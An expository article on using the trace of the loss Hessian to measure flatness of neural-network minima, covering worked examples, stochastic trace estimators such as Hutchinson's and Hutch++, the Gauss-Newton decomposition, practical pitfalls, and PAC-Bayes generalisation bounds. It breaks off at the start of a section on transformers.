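# The trace of the Hessian as a measure of flatness at loss minima, and where it misleads

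## The Hessian, its trace and the idea of a flat minimum

The Hessian of a neural network's training loss is the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves around a given setting of the network's parameters. Its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries, summarizes that curvature in one number, which deep learning researchers often use to measure how flat a trained network's solution is. A solution is flat if small changes to the parameters raise the loss only a little, and sharp if they raise it a lot. Interest in flatness comes from a hypothesis, more than thirty years old, that networks at flat solutions do better on unseen data. Both the hypothesis and the use of the trace to test it are disputed. Critics object that very different patterns of curvature can have the same trace, and that rewriting a network can change its trace without changing its predictions.

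### A loss with two parameters

A network's d adjustable parameters, or weights, form a point w in d-dimensional space. The training loss L(w) measures how badly the network fits its training examples with those weights. Large networks have billions of parameters, but two are enough to define everything needed here.

Take a model that receives two inputs and predicts w₁ times the first plus w₂ times the second. It has two training examples. For the inputs (2, 1) the right output is 3, and for the inputs (1, 2) it is also 3. With the mean squared error as the loss,

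L(w₁, w₂) = ½ [(2w₁ + w₂ − 3)² + (w₁ + 2w₂ − 3)²].

The gradient is the vector of first derivatives of L, one per parameter. It gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and training algorithms step in roughly the opposite direction. At w = (1, 1) both errors are zero, so the loss and the gradient are zero. Squared errors cannot be negative, so no nearby point has a lower loss and this point is a minimum.

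The Hessian H is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope along parameter i changes as parameter j moves. For a smooth loss, the order of differentiation doesn't matter, so H is symmetric. In the example, both diagonal entries equal 5 and both off-diagonal entries equal 4. Moving w₁ alone by 0.1 away from the minimum therefore raises the loss by ½ × 5 × 0.1² = 0.025.

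That is neither the steepest nor the gentlest way to leave the minimum. The steepest and gentlest directions are eigenvectors of H, which are directions v that the matrix scales without turning, so that Hv = λv. The scaling factor λ is the eigenvalue, and it equals the curvature of the loss along v. Here the direction (1, 1), which increases both parameters equally, has eigenvalue 9. The direction (1, −1), which increases one and decreases the other, has eigenvalue 1. A step of length 0.1 raises the loss by 0.045 along the first and by 0.005 along the second, and a step of the same length in any other direction raises it by an amount in between. The full list of eigenvalues, here 9 and 1, is the spectrum, and the largest is the top eigenvalue.

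### Why a minimum has no negative eigenvalues

Near any point w, a smooth loss is close to its second-order Taylor expansion. For a small displacement δ and gradient g,

L(w + δ) ≈ L(w) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ.

At a minimum g is zero, so the middle term disappears. If δ is a step of length t along a unit eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, the last term equals ½λt². If λ were negative, a short enough step along that eigenvector would lower the loss, so w would not be a minimum. Every eigenvalue is therefore zero or positive, and the trace is zero only if every eigenvalue is zero. A point where no eigenvalue is negative may still not be a minimum. The function x² − y⁴ has eigenvalues 2 and 0 at the origin, yet any move from there along y lowers it.

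Zero eigenvalues are common in deep learning. If we delete the second training example above, the remaining loss, (2w₁ + w₂ − 3)², is zero along the whole line 2w₁ + w₂ = 3. Its Hessian has eigenvalues 10 and 0, and the zero eigenvalue corresponds to the direction of the line. Large networks are often in the same position because they have many more parameters than training examples. Wen, Ma and Li (2022) assume in their theory in *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?* that the minima form a connected surface, citing experiments that found essentially no barriers between different minima.

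In practice, training usually stops near a minimum rather than exactly at one, and there the argument about signs no longer holds. *On the Curvature of the Loss Landscape* (Pouplin, Roy and colleagues, 2023) points out that if half the eigenvalues are positive and half negative, they can cancel to a trace of zero at a saddle point that is not flat. For example, the Hessian of x² − y² has eigenvalues 2 and −2. A small trace is therefore evidence of flatness only where the negative eigenvalues are absent or negligible. Some papers state this as an assumption. *HAWQ-V2* (Dong, Yao and colleagues, 2019), which presents a method for choosing the numerical precision of each layer's weights, assumes a converged model with zero gradient and no negative eigenvalues.

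### Why the diagonal and the eigenvalues have the same sum

In the two-parameter example the diagonal entries add up to 5 + 5 = 10, and the eigenvalues to 9 + 1 = 10. This holds for every symmetric matrix, and the reason is short. Such a matrix has d perpendicular eigenvectors of length one. Write q_ik for component i of eigenvector k. Then each diagonal entry is a weighted sum of eigenvalues:

H_ii = λ₁q_i1² + λ₂q_i2² + … + λ_d q_id².

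In the sum of the diagonal entries, each λ_k is multiplied by the sum of the squared components of its eigenvector, which is 1 because the eigenvector has length one. The trace is therefore the sum of the eigenvalues. In the example, every component is ±1/√2, so every square is ½ and each diagonal entry is ½·9 + ½·1 = 5.

The identity is useful because it gives the sum of all the curvatures without computing any eigenvalues. For a large network, even the diagonal takes a lot of computation to find exactly, so researchers estimate the trace using random vectors. The Hessian of a mean loss is the mean of the Hessians, so the trace for the full training set is the mean of the traces for its equal-sized batches, as Pouplin and colleagues point out. In the example, each of the two training points has a trace of 10, and so does the pair.

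Unlike the top eigenvalue, the trace depends on all the Hessian's eigenvalues. Dong and colleagues illustrate this with 100x² + y² and 100x² + 99y². Both functions have a top eigenvalue of 200, but the second rises much faster along y, and its trace is 398 compared with 202 for the first.

### Total curvature and average curvature

Papers describe the trace inconsistently. *Flatness-Aware Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (Bruno, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) calls it a natural measure of "average curvature", while *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026), a benchmark of quantities that might predict test performance, calls it a summary of "total curvature". "Total" is accurate, because the trace is the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues. The average curvature is their mean, tr(H)/d, where d is the number of parameters. The objective that Bruno and colleagues minimise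 contains tr(H) without dividing by d.

For solutions of one network, d is fixed and the two quantities rank them identically. Once the networks or layers differ in size, the rankings can come apart, and which one to trust depends on the disturbance one has in mind. Dong and colleagues had to settle this because they compare layers of very different sizes within a network. Their argument assumes that rounding a layer's n weights displaces it by the same amount α along each of its n eigenvectors. The squared length of the displacement is then nα², and the loss rises by

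½α² tr(H) = ½ × (squared length) × tr(H)/n,

where H is now the Hessian of that layer alone. If two layers receive displacements of equal length, the one with the smaller tr(H)/n suffers the smaller rise, so HAWQ-V2 ranks layers by the mean eigenvalue. The assumption of equal displacement along every eigenvector is a strong one. The normalisation also depends on holding the total length fixed. If instead every weight shifts by the same typical amount whatever the size of the layer, a larger layer moves further in total, and the undivided trace is the right thing to compare.

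The trace and the mean eigenvalue diverge most clearly as networks get wider. *Universal Statistics of Fisher Information in Deep Neural Networks* (Karakida, Akaho and Amari, 2018) analyses the Fisher information matrix of fully connected networks with random weights as the width M, the number of units in each hidden layer, becomes large. For a squared-error loss, this matrix equals the Hessian when the training error is zero. Its mean eigenvalue falls in proportion to 1/M, while its largest eigenvalue grows in proportion to M. The number of parameters grows as M², so the trace, which is the mean eigenvalue times that number, grows in proportion to M. Doubling the width therefore halves the mean eigenvalue and doubles the trace, so the wider network is flatter by the first measure and sharper by the second.

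These results are about random weights, so they may not hold at trained minima. The trend with width also depends on how one scales the weights and learning rates as the network grows. *Super Consistency of Neural Network Landscapes and Learning Rate Transfer* (2024) reports that, during training, the suitably rescaled top eigenvalue stayed nearly the same across widths under one scaling convention and shrank as width increased under another. The top eigenvalue is not the trace, but comparisons of the trace between networks of different width also seem to partly reflect the scaling convention.

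### Where the interest in flatness came from

A network generalises if it performs well on examples outside its training set. The generalisation gap is its test loss minus its training loss. An interpolating solution is a setting of the parameters that fits every training example exactly, as (1, 1) does in the two-parameter model. Wen and colleagues recall the well-known finding that large networks can fit even randomly assigned labels, where there is no pattern to learn. A training loss of zero is therefore weak evidence that a network will generalise. Some other property has to separate the interpolating solutions that generalise from those that don't, and flatness is one candidate.

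Pouplin and colleagues trace the hypothesis to Buntine (1991), Hinton and van Camp (1993), and Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's *Flat Minima* (1997). Hochreiter and Schmidhuber defined a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space in which the error stays roughly constant. They wanted flat minima because of the minimum description length principle, which prefers the model that allows the shortest complete description of the data.

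Suppose a sender has to transmit a network's weights to a receiver. For each weight, the sender starts with the interval of permitted values and halves it repeatedly, writing one bit each time to mark which half contains the weight. The sender stops once the remaining interval is within the weight's tolerance, the amount by which the weight can move without noticeably changing the network's outputs. Halving the tolerance adds one bit. At a flat minimum many weights can be rounded coarsely, so the message is short. By the minimum description length principle, such a network is simple and should overfit less.

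The message length in this argument is a sum of logarithms of the tolerances. When each eigenvector lines up with a single weight, the tolerance of weight i is proportional to 1/√λ_i, so the number of bits needed to describe that weight grows with the logarithm of λ_i. The total length therefore depends on the product of the eigenvalues, whereas the trace is their sum. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber also required the region to be equally flat along every weight, because among boxes of equal volume, the one that meets this condition has the smallest average error. Takeishi (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation*, repeats the point that flatness alone does not guarantee a short description.

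Their experiments were small by present standards. In one, networks with 20 hidden units learned to classify points in a plane from 200 noisy examples. Over ten paired runs, the test error of ordinary training was 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points above that of the best possible rule, while the flat-minimum search was at most 0.25 points above it. This supports the penalty they used, which they built from first derivatives of the network's outputs, but it is not direct evidence for the trace.

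Much of the later work on flatness started from a practical problem. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step. Larger batches would make it easier to spread the computation over many processors, but practitioners had noticed that they led to worse test accuracy. Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, trained six networks on image and speech data, once with batches of 256 examples and once with batches of a tenth of the training set. Each configuration ran from five random starting points. Training accuracy was above 98% on average in every case. Test accuracy was lower with large batches on all six networks, by amounts ranging from 0.2 percentage points on handwritten digits to 5.3 on a harder image task. (Keskar and colleagues call this drop the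 "generalization gap", which differs from the usual meaning given above.)

Keskar and colleagues attributed the drop to sharp minima. In their account, noise in small-batch gradients pushes training out of sharp basins and lets it settle in flat ones, whereas large-batch gradients have too little noise to do so. They described sharp minima as having many large positive Hessian eigenvalues, but computing those took too much computation, so they measured the highest loss reachable within a small box around the solution, relative to the loss at its centre. With the larger of their two boxes, this value was roughly 9 to 220 times higher for the large-batch solutions, depending on the network. For a small enough box, it is related to the top eigenvalue, so these experiments do not test the trace either. They also noticed that the loss around large-batch solutions rose steeply in only about 5%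 of the space and was fairly flat in most other directions.

Within a year, *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) challenged this causal explanation. It argued that large-batch runs generalize worse because they make fewer updates for the same amount of data, and that giving them more updates closes the gap. A later survey, *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), describes the evidence for this view and cites ImageNet training with batches of up to 8,192 images and no loss of accuracy. If this is right, the sharpness that Keskar and colleagues measured accompanied poor test accuracy in their runs but did not necessarily cause it.

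### Two minima with the same trace

Two hypothetical minima, A and B, each have 100 parameters. The Hessian at A has one eigenvalue of 100 and ninety-nine eigenvalues of 0, while every eigenvalue at B is 1. Both Hessians have a trace of 100 and a mean eigenvalue of 1.

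## Estimating the trace in a large network

Minima A and B have only 100 parameters each, so a computer can store all 10,000 entries of either Hessian and add up the diagonal. This soon becomes impractical for larger networks, because the number of entries grows as the square of the number of parameters. Granziol (2020), in *Flatness is a False Friend*, studies an image classifier with 36,546,980 parameters, which is small by current standards. Its Hessian has about 1.3 × 10¹⁵ entries, which would take up more than five petabytes at four bytes each. Researchers instead estimate the trace from products of the Hessian with random vectors, which they can compute without storing the matrix.

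### Hessian-vector products

Let z be a fixed vector with one entry per parameter, and let g be the gradient of the loss. The inner product gᵀz is a single number that depends on w. Its derivative with respect to w_i is the sum, over all j, of z_j times the rate at which g_j changes with w_i. Those rates are the Hessian entries H_ij, so the sum is entry i of Hz:

∇(gᵀz) = Hz.

Automatic differentiation, which computes gradients in deep learning, can differentiate any number a program calculates, using a few times the computation needed to calculate that number. A researcher uses it to compute g, takes the inner product of g and z, and then differentiates the result. Liu, Yu and Lin (2023), in *Regularizing Deep Neural Networks with Stochastic Estimators of Hessian Trace*, count two gradient computations and two inner products for each value of zᵀHz. As with an ordinary gradient, the amount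 of computation grows in proportion to the number of parameters, not to its square.

The two-parameter example from the previous section has the gradient g = (5w₁ + 4w₂ − 9, 4w₁ + 5w₂ − 9). For z = (1, −1), gᵀz is w₁ − w₂. Its gradient is (1, −1), so zᵀHz = 2. For z = (1, 1), gᵀz is 9w₁ + 9w₂ − 18. Its gradient is (9, 9), so zᵀHz = 18. The mean of 2 and 18 is 10, which is the trace of H.

### Hutchinson's estimator

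Hutchinson's estimator uses the same calculation for any number of parameters. It uses s independent random vectors z, called probes. The d entries of each probe are drawn independently, either from +1 and −1 with equal probability or from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. For each probe, we compute Hz and then zᵀHz, and the average of the s values estimates the trace. *Randomized algorithms in numerical linear algebra for scientific computing* (Epperly, Kressner and Nakatsukasa, 2026) calls this the Girard–Hutchinson estimator, because Girard proposed it in 1987, two years before Hutchinson's paper.

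To see that the estimator is unbiased, write out the product:

zᵀHz = Σ_i Σ_j H_ij z_i z_j.

If i and j differ, z_i and z_j are independent with mean zero, so their product has mean zero and the off-diagonal entries of H contribute nothing to the expected value of zᵀHz. If i = j, the product is z_i², which has mean 1. The expected value is therefore Σ_i H_ii = tr(H). The argument does not require w to be a minimum.

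The variance depends on the kind of probe. A Gaussian vector has the same distribution after any rotation, so its components u_k along the eigenvectors of H are also independent standard Gaussians, and zᵀHz = Σ_k λ_k u_k². Each u_k² has variance 2, which gives

Var(zᵀHz) = 2 Σ_k λ_k² = 2‖H‖_F².

Here ‖H‖_F² is the squared Frobenius norm of H, the sum of its squared entries, which equals the sum of its squared eigenvalues.

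With random signs, z_i² is always exactly 1, so the diagonal entries contribute the same amount to every probe and only the off-diagonal entries cause variation. *The Composition Gap in Dataset Distillation* (2026) gives a short derivation. The error of one probe is 2 Σ_{i<j} H_ij z_i z_j. The products z_i z_j for different pairs are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, so the variance is four times the sum of H_ij² over all pairs, or

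Var(zᵀHz) = 2(‖H‖_F² − Σ_i H_ii²).

In the two-parameter example, the variance is 2 × (82 − 50) = 64, so the standard deviation is 8. This matches the two possible values, 2 and 18, which are each 8 away from 10. With a Gaussian probe, the variance would be 164.

The accuracy of a single-probe estimate depends heavily on the spectrum, as minima A and B show. The squared eigenvalues sum to 10,000 at A and 100 at B, so one Gaussian probe has a standard deviation of about 141 at A and about 14 at B, although the true trace is 100 at both. At A the probe's value is 100u², where u is the component of z along the only curved direction. This value falls below 100 about two times in three and exceeds 400 about one time in twenty. At B the probe's value is a sum of a hundred independent terms, whose fluctuations largely cancel. Averaging s probes divides the variance by s, so reducing the standard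 deviation to 10 takes 200 probes at A and only 2 at B.

No minimum gives a larger standard deviation, relative to the trace, than A. At a minimum no eigenvalue is negative, so the sum of the squared eigenvalues is at most the square of their sum. The standard deviation of the estimate from s Gaussian probes is therefore at most √(2/s) times the trace. This bound can fail away from a minimum, because negative eigenvalues can cancel positive ones in the trace but not in the sum of squares.

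Random-sign probes do better than Gaussian probes at B, where the Hessian is the identity matrix and every random-sign probe gives exactly 100. At A the result depends on the direction of the curvature. If the curved direction lies along a single weight, the Hessian is diagonal and every probe is again exact. If it is spread evenly over all 100 weights, the standard deviation is about 141, nearly the same as for Gaussian probes. *Hutchinson's Estimator is Bad at Kronecker-Trace-Estimation* (2023) proves that the variance of one random-sign probe is at most (2 − 2/d) tr(H)² when no eigenvalue is negative, and the evenly spread case reaches this bound.

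Epperly and colleagues advise against Gaussian probes for plain trace estimation, since random signs never have a higher variance. They also warn against sampling single diagonal entries at random and multiplying by d. That method is unbiased too, but if the curved direction of A lies along one weight, it gives 10,000 one time in a hundred and 0 otherwise. With any of these probes, the error shrinks only as 1/√s, so each further decimal digit of accuracy requires a hundred times as many probes.

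### Finite differences and lower-variance estimators

A researcher can also estimate zᵀHz without second derivatives. In the Taylor expansions of L(w + ρz) and L(w − ρz), for a small number ρ, the gradient terms have opposite signs and cancel in the sum, so

zᵀHz ≈ [L(w + ρz) + L(w − ρz) − 2L(w)] / ρ².

*CR-SAM* (Wu, Luo and Wunsch, 2023) uses this formula because it requires only loss values, which processors can compute in parallel. Its training method then replaces the random z with the direction of the gradient, so the result is the curvature along that one direction and no longer an estimate of the trace. Choosing ρ is difficult. A probe has length of about √d, so with a million parameters and ρ = 0.001 the step has length of about 1, which may be too far for the quadratic approximation to hold. A much smaller ρ magnifies rounding errors. Single-precision arithmetic stores a loss near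 0.1 to within about 4 × 10⁻⁹, and with ρ = 10⁻⁵, dividing by ρ² turns that error into nearly 40.

Other methods keep the exact products and reduce the variance. *Hutch++* (2020) starts from the fact that a few large eigenvalues cause most of the noise. The method multiplies H by a handful of random vectors. The products lean towards the steepest eigenvectors, because H stretches those components most. From the products it builds a set of perpendicular unit vectors, the columns of a matrix Q, and splits the trace:

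tr(H) = tr(QᵀHQ) + tr((I − QQᵀ)H(I − QQᵀ)).

It computes the first term exactly, with one more Hessian-vector product per column of Q, and uses Hutchinson's estimator only for the second.

At A, this method gives the exact trace with three Hessian-vector products, whereas 200 plain Gaussian probes still leave an error of about 10. Multiplying H by a single random vector gives a vector along the one curved direction, so the first term is 100 and the second is 0. At B the method is of little use, because one column of Q accounts for only 1 of the 100. Epperly and colleagues show that, for any Hessian without negative eigenvalues, about 5/ε products are enough for a typical relative error of ε, whereas plain Gaussian probes can require 2/ε². For an error of 1%, that is about 500 products instead of 20,000. The method needs more memory, because Q has one full-length vector per column. With 21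 columns, Q would take about 3 gigabytes for Granziol's 36.5-million-parameter network.

*XTrace* (2023) removes the need to decide how to split the random vectors between building Q and probing the remainder. It leaves out one vector, builds Q from the others, probes the remainder with the one left out, and averages over every choice of that vector. *Two Variations on the XTrace Algorithm* (Hallman, 2025) reduces the variance further by also averaging over random rotations of the vectors. In a comparison by Epperly and colleagues on matrices from quantum physics, Hutch++, XTrace and the plain estimator performed about equally well when the eigenvalues decayed slowly, but Hutch++ and XTrace were clearly better when they decayed fast.

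Networks may well belong to the second group. In *A Deeper Look at the Hessian Eigenspectrum of Deep Neural Networks*, Sankar, Khasbage and colleagues found that several image classifiers had about as many outlying large eigenvalues as classes. For a ten-class problem, a Q with a few dozen columns might therefore remove much of the noise. Even so, they used the plain estimator, as did Liu and colleagues.

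### The Gauss–Newton split

The chain rule splits the Hessian into two parts that behave very differently. Take a network with one output f and a loss ℓ(f) on one training example. The slope of the loss along w_i is ℓ′(f) ∂f/∂w_i, and differentiating this along w_j gives

H_ij = ℓ″(f) (∂f/∂w_i)(∂f/∂w_j) + ℓ′(f) ∂²f/∂w_i∂w_j.

For a whole training set, each part is the mean over the examples. The first part is the Gauss–Newton matrix G, which contains only first derivatives of the network. For any direction v, vᵀGv is the mean of ℓ″(f)(vᵀ∇f)², which is never negative if the loss is a convex function of the output, as squared error and cross-entropy (the standard loss for classification) are. The second part is the residual part R, which contains the network's second derivatives multiplied by ℓ′(f). With several outputs, ℓ″ becomes a matrix and R a sum over outputs, but vᵀGv is still never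 negative for a convex loss. *Analytic Insights into Structure and Rank of Neural Network Hessian Maps* (2021) calls the two parts the outer-product Hessian and the functional Hessian. Singh, Hofmann and Schölkopf (2023) point out in *The Hessian perspective into the Nature of Convolutional Neural Networks* that every negative eigenvalue of H is due to R.

For the squared error ℓ = (f − y)², where y is the right output, ℓ′ is 2(f − y) and ℓ″ is 2. At an interpolating solution f = y on every example, so R is zero and

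tr(H) = 2 × the mean over training examples of ‖∇f‖²,

where ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. (If the loss is written with a factor of ½, the constant is 1. With several outputs, their squared gradient norms add up.) In the two-parameter model, the gradient of the output is simply the input, (2, 1) or (1, 2), whose squared length is 5, and 2 × 5 gives the trace of 10. The trace at such a solution thus measures how strongly the network's outputs on the training data respond to changes in its weights.

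With cross-entropy, ℓ′ shrinks as the fit improves but never reaches zero at finite weights, so R does not vanish entirely. Sankar and colleagues nevertheless found that R's eigenvalues were mostly close to zero in their networks, and that the spectra of H and G almost overlapped. Cross-entropy also offers another way to estimate tr(G), through an identity that Dangel, Kunstner and Hennig (2019) use in *BackPACK*, their software for computing curvature. If one draws each example's label at random from the network's predicted probabilities, the expected squared length of that example's gradient, averaged over the examples, equals tr(G). Using the true labels instead would give almost zero for a network that fits its training data well, whatever its curvature.

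### Why the residual part drops out in ReLU networks

In a ReLU network, each hidden unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Take one weight in such a network and hold the others fixed. The weight multiplies a number from an earlier layer, which does not depend on that weight. Every later step is an addition, a multiplication by a fixed weight or a ReLU. The output, as a function of this one weight, is therefore a series of straight segments joined at kinks, and on each segment ∂²f/∂w_i² is zero. The diagonal of R is zero wherever the loss is differentiable, and

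tr(H) = tr(G)

throughout training, not only at a minimum. *Beyond Folklore* (2019) makes the same point about the whole block of the Hessian that belongs to one layer, since a layer's output is linear in its own weights.

The result requires that no two layers share a weight. A convolutional layer meets this requirement even though it applies the same weights at many positions in an image, because these copies never multiply each other. If two successive layers share a weight w, the output can contain w²x, whose second derivative with respect to w is 2x. The result also depends on the activation function. *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) derives the exact trace for a network with smooth activations, and the formula includes the second derivative of the activation function.

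Since the diagonal of R is zero, its eigenvalues add up to zero, and its negative curvature has no effect on the trace. The trace can therefore be small where the loss curves steeply, as in a network with two weights. Let the output be f = w₂ × ReLU(w₁x), with a single training example x = 1, y = 1 and the loss (f − y)². At w₁ = w₂ = 0.1, both diagonal entries of the Hessian are 0.02 and both off-diagonal entries are −1.96. The eigenvalues are 1.98 and −1.94, so the loss curves steeply upwards in one direction and steeply downwards in another, but the trace is only 0.04.

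R also adds noise to the estimate, even though it contributes nothing to the trace. In this example, a single Gaussian probe has a standard deviation of 3.9 for H and 0.06 for G, with a mean of 0.04 for both. Probing G can therefore be the better choice for a ReLU network. The identity is also useful for checking software. With a convex loss, the true trace for such a network cannot be negative, so a clearly negative estimate means that there are too few probes or that some part of the network breaks the conditions.

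### Weight decay, batch normalisation and the choice of data

Weight decay keeps weights small, often by adding the penalty (α/2)‖w‖² to the loss. The penalty's Hessian is α times the identity matrix, so it raises every eigenvalue by α and the trace by αd, where d is the number of parameters. With a typical α of 0.0005, the change in the top eigenvalue is negligible, but the trace of Granziol's 36.5-million-parameter network rises by about 18,000. The same α would add about 5,500 to the trace of ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11 million parameters, for which Wu and colleagues measured traces between about 8,000 and 33,000, depending on the training method. Many programs apply weight decay directly in the update step instead of in the loss, so the computed Hessian doesn't include it. Two groups can therefore report very different traces for the same network unless both leave the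 penalty out or subtract αd afterwards.

Batch normalisation layers shift and rescale each unit's values to a standard mean and variance. In training mode they take the mean and variance from the current batch, and in evaluation mode they use stored averages. The loss is therefore a different function of the weights in each mode, and its curvature differs too. Granziol trained the 36.5-million-parameter network with and without weight decay and compared the Frobenius norms of the two Hessians. Weight decay made the norm about 400 times larger in training mode and about 5 million times larger in evaluation mode. These are not traces, but there is no reason to expect the trace to be unaffected by the choice of mode. Granziol argues for evaluation mode because the network makes its predictions in that mode.

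In training mode, the loss on one example depends on the other examples in its batch, as Dangel and colleagues note, so the measured trace changes with batch size and composition. The batch variance also depends on the weights, and dividing by it makes the output a curved function of each weight, so tr(H) = tr(G) no longer holds even with ReLU units.

Computing the loss on only part of the training data saves time but adds an error that more probes on the same data cannot remove. Suppose 1% of the examples have a trace of 1,000 and the rest have a trace of 0, so the true mean is 10. A random batch of 128 examples then gives a value with a standard deviation of about 9, and more than a quarter of such batches contain no high-trace examples. Networks trained with cross-entropy can come close to this pattern, because examples they classify with near certainty contribute almost no curvature.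 If a fresh batch is drawn for every probe, the errors from sampling data and from sampling probes both shrink as probes are added. Alternatively, computing Hz batch by batch at the same weights and averaging the results, weighted by batch size, gives the exact product for the full training set.

Published values also differ in which parameters and data they cover. Liu and colleagues leave out the bias parameters, the constants that each unit adds to its input, so their estimate covers only part of the diagonal. Wu and colleagues computed their ResNet-18 traces on test data, and found that during training the trace on the test set could be 50 times the trace on the training set.

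## The case for the trace: average response to small random changes

If we add a small random vector to the weights of a trained network, the loss rises on average by an amount proportional to the trace. This relationship is the main argument for using the trace as a measure of flatness. It also connects the trace to theorems about test loss and explains how training methods can lower the trace without computing second derivatives.

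### The expected rise in loss

Let w be a minimum of the loss L, and let δ be a vector of d independent Gaussian entries with mean 0 and standard deviation s. The average sharpness at w is the average of L(w + δ) − L(w) over many draws of δ. We can Taylor-expand this difference in δ and average the first-, second-, third- and fourth-order terms separately.

The first-order term is zero at a minimum. The second-order term is ½δᵀHδ, and since δ is s times a Gaussian probe, its average is (s²/2) tr(H). Each part of the third-order term contains a product of three components of δ. The vectors δ and −δ are equally likely and give this product opposite signs, so its average is zero. The fourth-order term survives and is proportional to s⁴. With E for the average over δ,

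E[L(w + δ)] − L(w) = (s²/2) tr(H) + (s⁴/8) Σ_i Σ_j ∂⁴L/∂w_i²∂w_j² + …

The trace therefore determines the leading term of the average increase in loss, which we can define and measure without the Hessian. In the two-parameter model the loss is exactly quadratic, so this term is the entire average increase, and noise with s = 0.1 raises the loss by 0.05 on average.

The double sum has d² entries, so in a large network s may have to be very small before the first term dominates. Zhang, Li and Ju (2023), in *Noise Stability Optimization for Finding Flat Minima*, checked the approximation on fine-tuned networks, which start from weights trained on another task. They added Gaussian noise to the final weights and averaged the rise in training loss over 100 draws. The result differed from (s²/2) tr(H) by less than 3%. They chose the range of noise sizes separately for each architecture because the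 weights differ in scale, and the agreement may not hold for larger noise.

By the same reasoning, the mean eigenvalue tr(H)/d is the average curvature along a random direction. Let u be a vector of length one that is equally likely to point in any direction. The squares of its components u_k along the d eigenvectors add up to 1, so by symmetry each has average 1/d. The curvature along u is the sum of λ_k u_k², so its average is tr(H)/d. In the two-parameter model this average is 5.

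Ahn, Jadbabaie and Sra (2024), in *How to Escape Sharp Minima with Random Perturbations*, define flatness as tr(H)/d, dividing by d because larger networks would otherwise tend to have larger traces. To support this choice, they cite proofs that, when a matrix is reconstructed from limited measurements, the minima with the smallest trace correspond to the true matrix. They also cite experiments in which the trace predicted a language model's accuracy on later tasks better than its pretraining loss did, and studies that found only a limited correlation between the top eigenvalue and generalisation.

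### How much the rise varies

An average can hide large differences between one perturbation and the next. To leading order the rise is (s²/2) zᵀHz, where z is a Gaussian probe, and the variance of zᵀHz is 2‖H‖_F². The rise therefore has a standard deviation of

(s²/√2) ‖H‖_F.

The Frobenius norm ‖H‖_F is 100 at minimum A and 10 at minimum B. The average rise in loss is 50s² at both, but the standard deviation is about 71s² at A and 7s² at B. As with the probes, most perturbations at A raise the loss by less than the average, and a few raise it by far more.

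The change in loss from a single random disturbance can differ from the average, which matters to someone who expects to disturb a network only once, for example by rounding its weights. The argument that connects the trace to test loss uses only the average.

### From random perturbations to test loss

If a network's weights were fixed before seeing the training data, its training loss would be a fair estimate of its test loss, with an error that shrinks as 1/√n for n training examples. This guarantee fails after training because the weights have been chosen to fit those examples. PAC-Bayes theory (PAC is "probably approximately correct") restores a guarantee by adding a penalty for how far training has moved the weights from a choice made without the data.

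The theory uses two probability distributions over weights. We choose the prior P before seeing the training data, for example a Gaussian with standard deviation s centered at the initial weights w₀. The posterior Q may depend on the data, and here it is a Gaussian with the same s centered at the trained weights w. Drawing weights from Q is the same as adding the noise δ to the trained weights.

The penalty depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P), which is the average, over draws from Q, of the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities. At the point w + δ this logarithm is

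(‖w + δ − w₀‖² − ‖δ‖²) / (2s²) = (‖w − w₀‖² + 2δᵀ(w − w₀)) / (2s²).

The term containing δ averages to zero, so KL(Q‖P) = ‖w − w₀‖²/(2s²). The penalty is large if training has moved the weights far relative to the size of the noise.

A standard PAC-Bayes theorem covers losses between 0 and 1 and training examples that are independent draws from the same source as the test data. With probability at least 1 − p over the choice of training set, the average test loss under Q is at most the average training loss under Q plus √[(KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/p)) / (2n)]. If we insert the two Gaussians and the expansion above, this becomes

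E[L_test(w + δ)] ≤ L(w) + (s²/2) tr(H) + (terms of order s⁴) + √[(‖w − w₀‖²/(2s²) + ln(2√n/p)) / (2n)].

The trace enters the bound through the training loss of the perturbed network. Increasing the noise size s enlarges the trace term but shrinks the complexity term under the square root. At a flat minimum we can use more noise, so the best achievable bound is lower.

The guarantee can be vacuous, meaning that it rules out no possible loss. Suppose a network has zero training loss, a trace of 1,000 and weights at a distance of 10 from where they started, with 50,000 training examples. If we ignore the logarithm and the s⁴ terms, the best noise size s is about 0.028. The trace term is then 0.40 and the complexity term 0.79, so the bound is 1.19, but the loss cannot exceed 1 anyway. With the best choice of s, the bound grows as the cube root of the trace, so halving the bound would require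 one-eighth the trace.

The bound applies to the perturbed network, so to conclude anything about w itself, we must assume that noise does not lower the test loss on average. The inequality also gives only an upper limit, so a network with a large trace may still generalise well.

Zhang and colleagues start from a version of the theorem in which the complexity term is proportional to KL(Q‖P)/n, without the square root. With the best noise size, their bound on the gap between test and training loss grows as √(αr²/n), where r is the largest distance that fine-tuning may move the weights. α is an upper limit on the trace at all weights within that distance, on unseen data as well as training data, so a small training-set trace at the final weights does not by itself make the bound small. *Anticorrelated Noise Injection for Improved Generalization* (2022) cites work from 2017 onwards as evidence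 that researchers can optimise PAC-Bayes bounds until they are practically useful.

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (Foret et al., 2020) uses the worst perturbation instead of the average one. Its theorem bounds the test loss by the highest training loss within a distance ρ of w, plus a term that increases with ‖w‖²/ρ². Near a minimum, the highest rise within that distance is ½ρ² times the top eigenvalue. With 100 weights, δ typically has a length of about 10s. The worst change of that length raises the loss by 5,000s² at A and 50s² at B, although the average rise is the same at both. The argument for the average is that a random change to a network with millions of weights almost never points in the steepest direction.

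### A trace bound for small transformers

In *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (May 2026), Lintilhac and Shaikh used the trace in a PAC-Bayes bound for transformers. Their networks learn functions of T-bit strings. Each function is a weighted sum of ω terms, and each term depends only on whether the number of ones among D chosen bits is even.

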